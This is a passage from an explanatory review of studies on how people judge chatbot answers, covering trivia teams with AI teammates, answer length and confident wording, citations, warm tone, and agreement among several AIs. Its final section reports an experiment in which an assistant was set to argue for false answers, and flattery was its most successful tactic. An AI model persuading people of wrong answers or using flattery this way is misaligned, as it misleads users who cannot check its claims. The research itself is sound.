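They made much better use of a warning sign in the similar cases. The AI had misjudged both of the similar people in 23 of the 78 cases where its prediction was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. People whose first answer was right kept it in 13 of 15 cases when they saw this sign, and in 11 of 23 when they didn't. To use the sign, they only had to notice that the AI had been wrong about similar people, not judge whether any feature deserved its weight.

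## What people look for in a chatbot's answer and what predicts that it is right

A rent website uses a short list of features that an owner can learn about. If she instead describes her flat to a chatbot and asks what rent to charge, every word of her message can affect the reply. The explanation that comes with the figure is more text from the same model, and may not describe how the model arrived at it. She therefore has to judge the answer by what she can observe, such as how long it is, how sure it sounds, whether it cites sources and whether a second chatbot agrees.

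A property of a chatbot's answer helps a user judge whether the answer is right only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones do. The same is true of a plausible list of features for an AI prediction. For each property, researchers can test whether people are more likely to follow answers that have it, and whether those answers are more likely to be right.

### Trivia teams with AI teammates

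*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used two trivia tournaments to study what people look for in an AI's answer and what predicts that it is right. Nine teams with 23 experienced players in total played 24 matches. Each team picked two AI teammates per match from a pool. There were 16 AI agents in all, which entrants in an open competition had built from language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For some questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, which the researchers recorded. The players then saw each AI's answer, its stated confidence and a short explanation, and gave a final answer that counted for points. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

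The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more than the 77.6% a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two AIs' answers. People working with AI seldom do this well. One likely reason these teams did is that the question writers looked for questions on which people and AI had different strengths.

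Gor and colleagues report 3.9% under-reliance and 1.7% over-reliance. Their appendix divides these cases by whether an AI had agreed with the team's first answer:

| Team's first answer | Did an AI agree with it? | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a right answer available from an AI | All cases | 998 | 3.9% kept a wrong answer |
| | Yes | 31 | 64.5% |
| | No | 967 | 2.0% |
| Right | All cases | 666 | 1.7% switched to a wrong answer |
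| | Yes | 604 | 0.5% |
| | No | 62 | 12.9% |

The over-reliance rate is low partly because at least one AI usually supported the team's right answer. When neither did, teams gave up a right answer in 12.9% of cases, still well below the 28.1% among people judging hotel reviews. These rates are only approximate, because the paper counts 1,664 right and wrong first answers in total but only 1,440 decisions.

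About half of the under-reliance errors (20 of 39) came from the 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but keeping an answer that an AI has confirmed is sensible if the team can't tell which AI is better. According to the appendix's figures, doing so helped the teams in about 600 cases and hurt them in 20.

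### Fifty-seven features of an explanation

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation to find out what made it convincing. Software computed 49 of them, such as the number of words and whether the explanation had quotation marks. GPT-4o rated the other eight, such as how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. The researchers then tested how well each feature on its own predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two explanations the players would choose.

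Understanding of the question was the best predictor of a right answer, with 76% accuracy, followed by coherent reasoning at 72%. The players' choices depended more on features visible at a glance. The presence of quotation marks predicted their choice 70% of the time, and similarity in meaning between the explanation and the question predicted it 66% of the time. Only grounding in evidence, which meant citing specific clues from the question, was among the top predictors of both right answers and players' choices. In one match, one AI agreed with the team and reported 95% confidence, while the other disagreed and reported 80%. The players switched to the second AI's answer, which was right, because they trusted its citation of the question more.

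The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because someone who always guessed that the AI was right would have been correct about 59% of the time if these answers were typical of the tournament, whereas guessing between two explanations gives 50%. Understanding and coherence may also be hard for a player to use. GPT-4o could often have answered the question correctly itself, and may have rated understanding highly because the answer was right. A player who could judge understanding equally well might not need the AI.

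The analysis is also correlational. An explanation that cites a clue will often quote it, so players who seemed to respond to quotation marks may have been responding to the clue. They may also have picked an answer because they recognised it as right, whatever the explanation looked like. When agreement among the AIs didn't decide the answer, players relied on their own knowledge in 75% of their decisions to revise an answer, and were right in 91% of those. Most chatbot users know less about what they are asking than these players, who had competed for an average of 3.2 years, so they may depend more on how an answer looks.

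Newer models have long surpassed the ones in the tournament, whose agents ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy. If a current model writes coherent explanations even when it is wrong, coherence will be a weaker sign of a right answer than it was in the tournament. No newer test of the same 57 features seems to exist.

### Length and confident wording

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, which researchers can use as a measure of its confidence, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the text conveys this confidence. The 301 participants read answers to exam or trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the probability that each was right.

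For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers chose questions with a wide range of model confidence, so the two models were right only about half of the time. The overestimate would be smaller on easier questions, but the choice of questions doesn't explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

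In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People's confidence ratings closely followed how sure the model said it was. People were also more confident in long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than in short ones (34 words), although the extra text didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

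Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the model gave its answer a low probability. These ratings were much closer to the model's real accuracy. But as with numerical confidence beside a classifier's prediction, this didn't make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate, probably because they knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

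The three models are well out of date, but a more recent study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), supports the concern about length. People checked AI-generated answers with the help of an AI's explanation of whether the source supported them. They worked quickly but relied too much on the explanation, and there was some evidence that long answers made this overreliance worse.

Newer evidence on expressed uncertainty is less encouraging than the 2024 result. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying uncertainty. Marking individual uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Showing the uncertainty of the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

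### Sources

A source lets people check an answer against something the chatbot didn't write. But mentioning a source can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens the source.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the messages that users wrote next. In about 369,000 cases, the user was replying to something that could be checked. Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The records may be missing some sources that users saw on screen. In 28.7% of cases, the user's next message asked for evidence or disputed the answer. Someone who looked the answer up and was satisfied would appear to have accepted it without question, so this figure doesn't measure how often users checked answers.

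People like answers with citations even when the citations are irrelevant. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared pairs of answers from chatbots that could search the web. Citations that didn't support the claim increased users' preference for an answer almost as much as those that did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, found that citations made 20 users trust answers from Microsoft's Copilot more, and that these users didn't feel the need to check them. Chatbots' design may encourage this. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine systems and concludes that they often serve as static decoration.

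Sources seem to help when people are trying to judge accuracy and can easily see the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data-analysis chatbot whose citations opened the steps and results behind each claim. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources were associated with less over-reliance.

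*To Believe or Not To Believe* found that people judged answers about as well with relevant passages from the source as with the whole document, and did so faster. People who saw an AI's explanation were also fast, but less accurate. An explanation is a second AI judgment that may also be wrong, so it is less useful than a passage for checking the answer.

### Warmth

Many chatbots praise the user's question and write in a friendly tone, which has no obvious connection to whether their answers are right. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some participants saw the answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!"

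People's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm. The researchers emphasise this result, but the odds of agreeing with a right answer also nearly doubled, and that increase just missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people agree more often in general. It had no significant effect on how many questions they got right.

Participants were free to look up the answers, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person, with 82 people consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The chatbot's tone and the correctness of its answer had no detectable effect on checking. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, which helped them when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

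The effect of warmth didn't appear in a test with a newer model. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. A chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. Warmth alone made the chatbot about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, and didn't detectably change people's decisions. Whatever the chatbot's style, 54–60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it afterwards.

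The newer model may not be the reason for the difference. The chatbot used arguments that the researchers had written in advance, and the task was a judgment about a budget rather than a factual question. Because the task had no right answer, the experiment can't show whether warmth increases over-reliance.

### Agreement among several AIs

An owner who doubts one chatbot's answer can ask another. As with a radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. In an invented example, two AIs are each right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases:

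| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 76 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Disagree | 32 | 8 |
| Chance they are right when they agree | 94% | 83% |

The AIs that share errors agree more often, but the owner learns little more from their agreement than from asking just one of them.

Different language models make some of the same errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' mistakes in maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models scored 0.76 to 0.78, but each model scored only 0.52 to 0.60 against the human experts' consensus. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that when AIs answered medical questions separately, their agreement was moderately useful for identifying wrong answers. After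 they consulted each other, they agreed on nearly everything, so their agreement was of little use for this, and the system was no more accurate.

People respond strongly to agreement between AIs. When both AI teammates gave the same right answer, the trivia teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched to an AI's answer 45% of the time, even if one of the AIs was right. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that agreement among AI agents influenced people more on factual questions than on questions of value.

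Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured how agreement affects both kinds of reliance error. Their 348 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Each participant worked on one of these tasks, and most saw advice from one, three or five AIs. These were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The table gives the results for panels of three, counting the majority's answer as the advice:

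| Task | Switched to right advice: unanimous panel | Switched to right advice: split panel | Held firm against wrong advice: unanimous panel | Held firm against wrong advice: split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When the AIs all agreed, people were less likely to reject correct advice and more likely to accept wrong advice. Unanimity was a useful sign in this experiment because unanimous AIs were usually right. With three AIs instead of one, people's accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five AIs were no better than three, and when the five split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

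These results come from models that differed by design. An owner who consults several chatbots may trust their agreement just as much without knowing how many errors the chatbots share.

### Telling true answers from false ones without feedback

In ordinary use, a chatbot's right and wrong answers differ in many ways. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had the same model argue for right answers in some conversations and wrong ones in others. In the first of four experiments, 123 students discussed five questions, mostly on science and probability, with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. On the last question, the assistant always argued against the student's original answer. Students adopted its answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance.

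The researchers had chosen a last question that the student was unsure about, which made persuasion easier. Across all four experiments, they found that true claims had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answers. Of the assistants' strategies, flattery was most strongly associated with success.

Participants learned to distrust a bad assistant only when they found out the right answers. With feedback after each conversation, they followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, but a more capable model would presumably be at least as good at defending a false answer. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to mislead, so their mistakes may be easier to notice than the ones in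 this study.

The trivia players had much better conditions for learning, because they could see during play which AIs were right. When their two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Each round had different questions, so some of this improvement may have come from the questions rather than from learning about the AIs.
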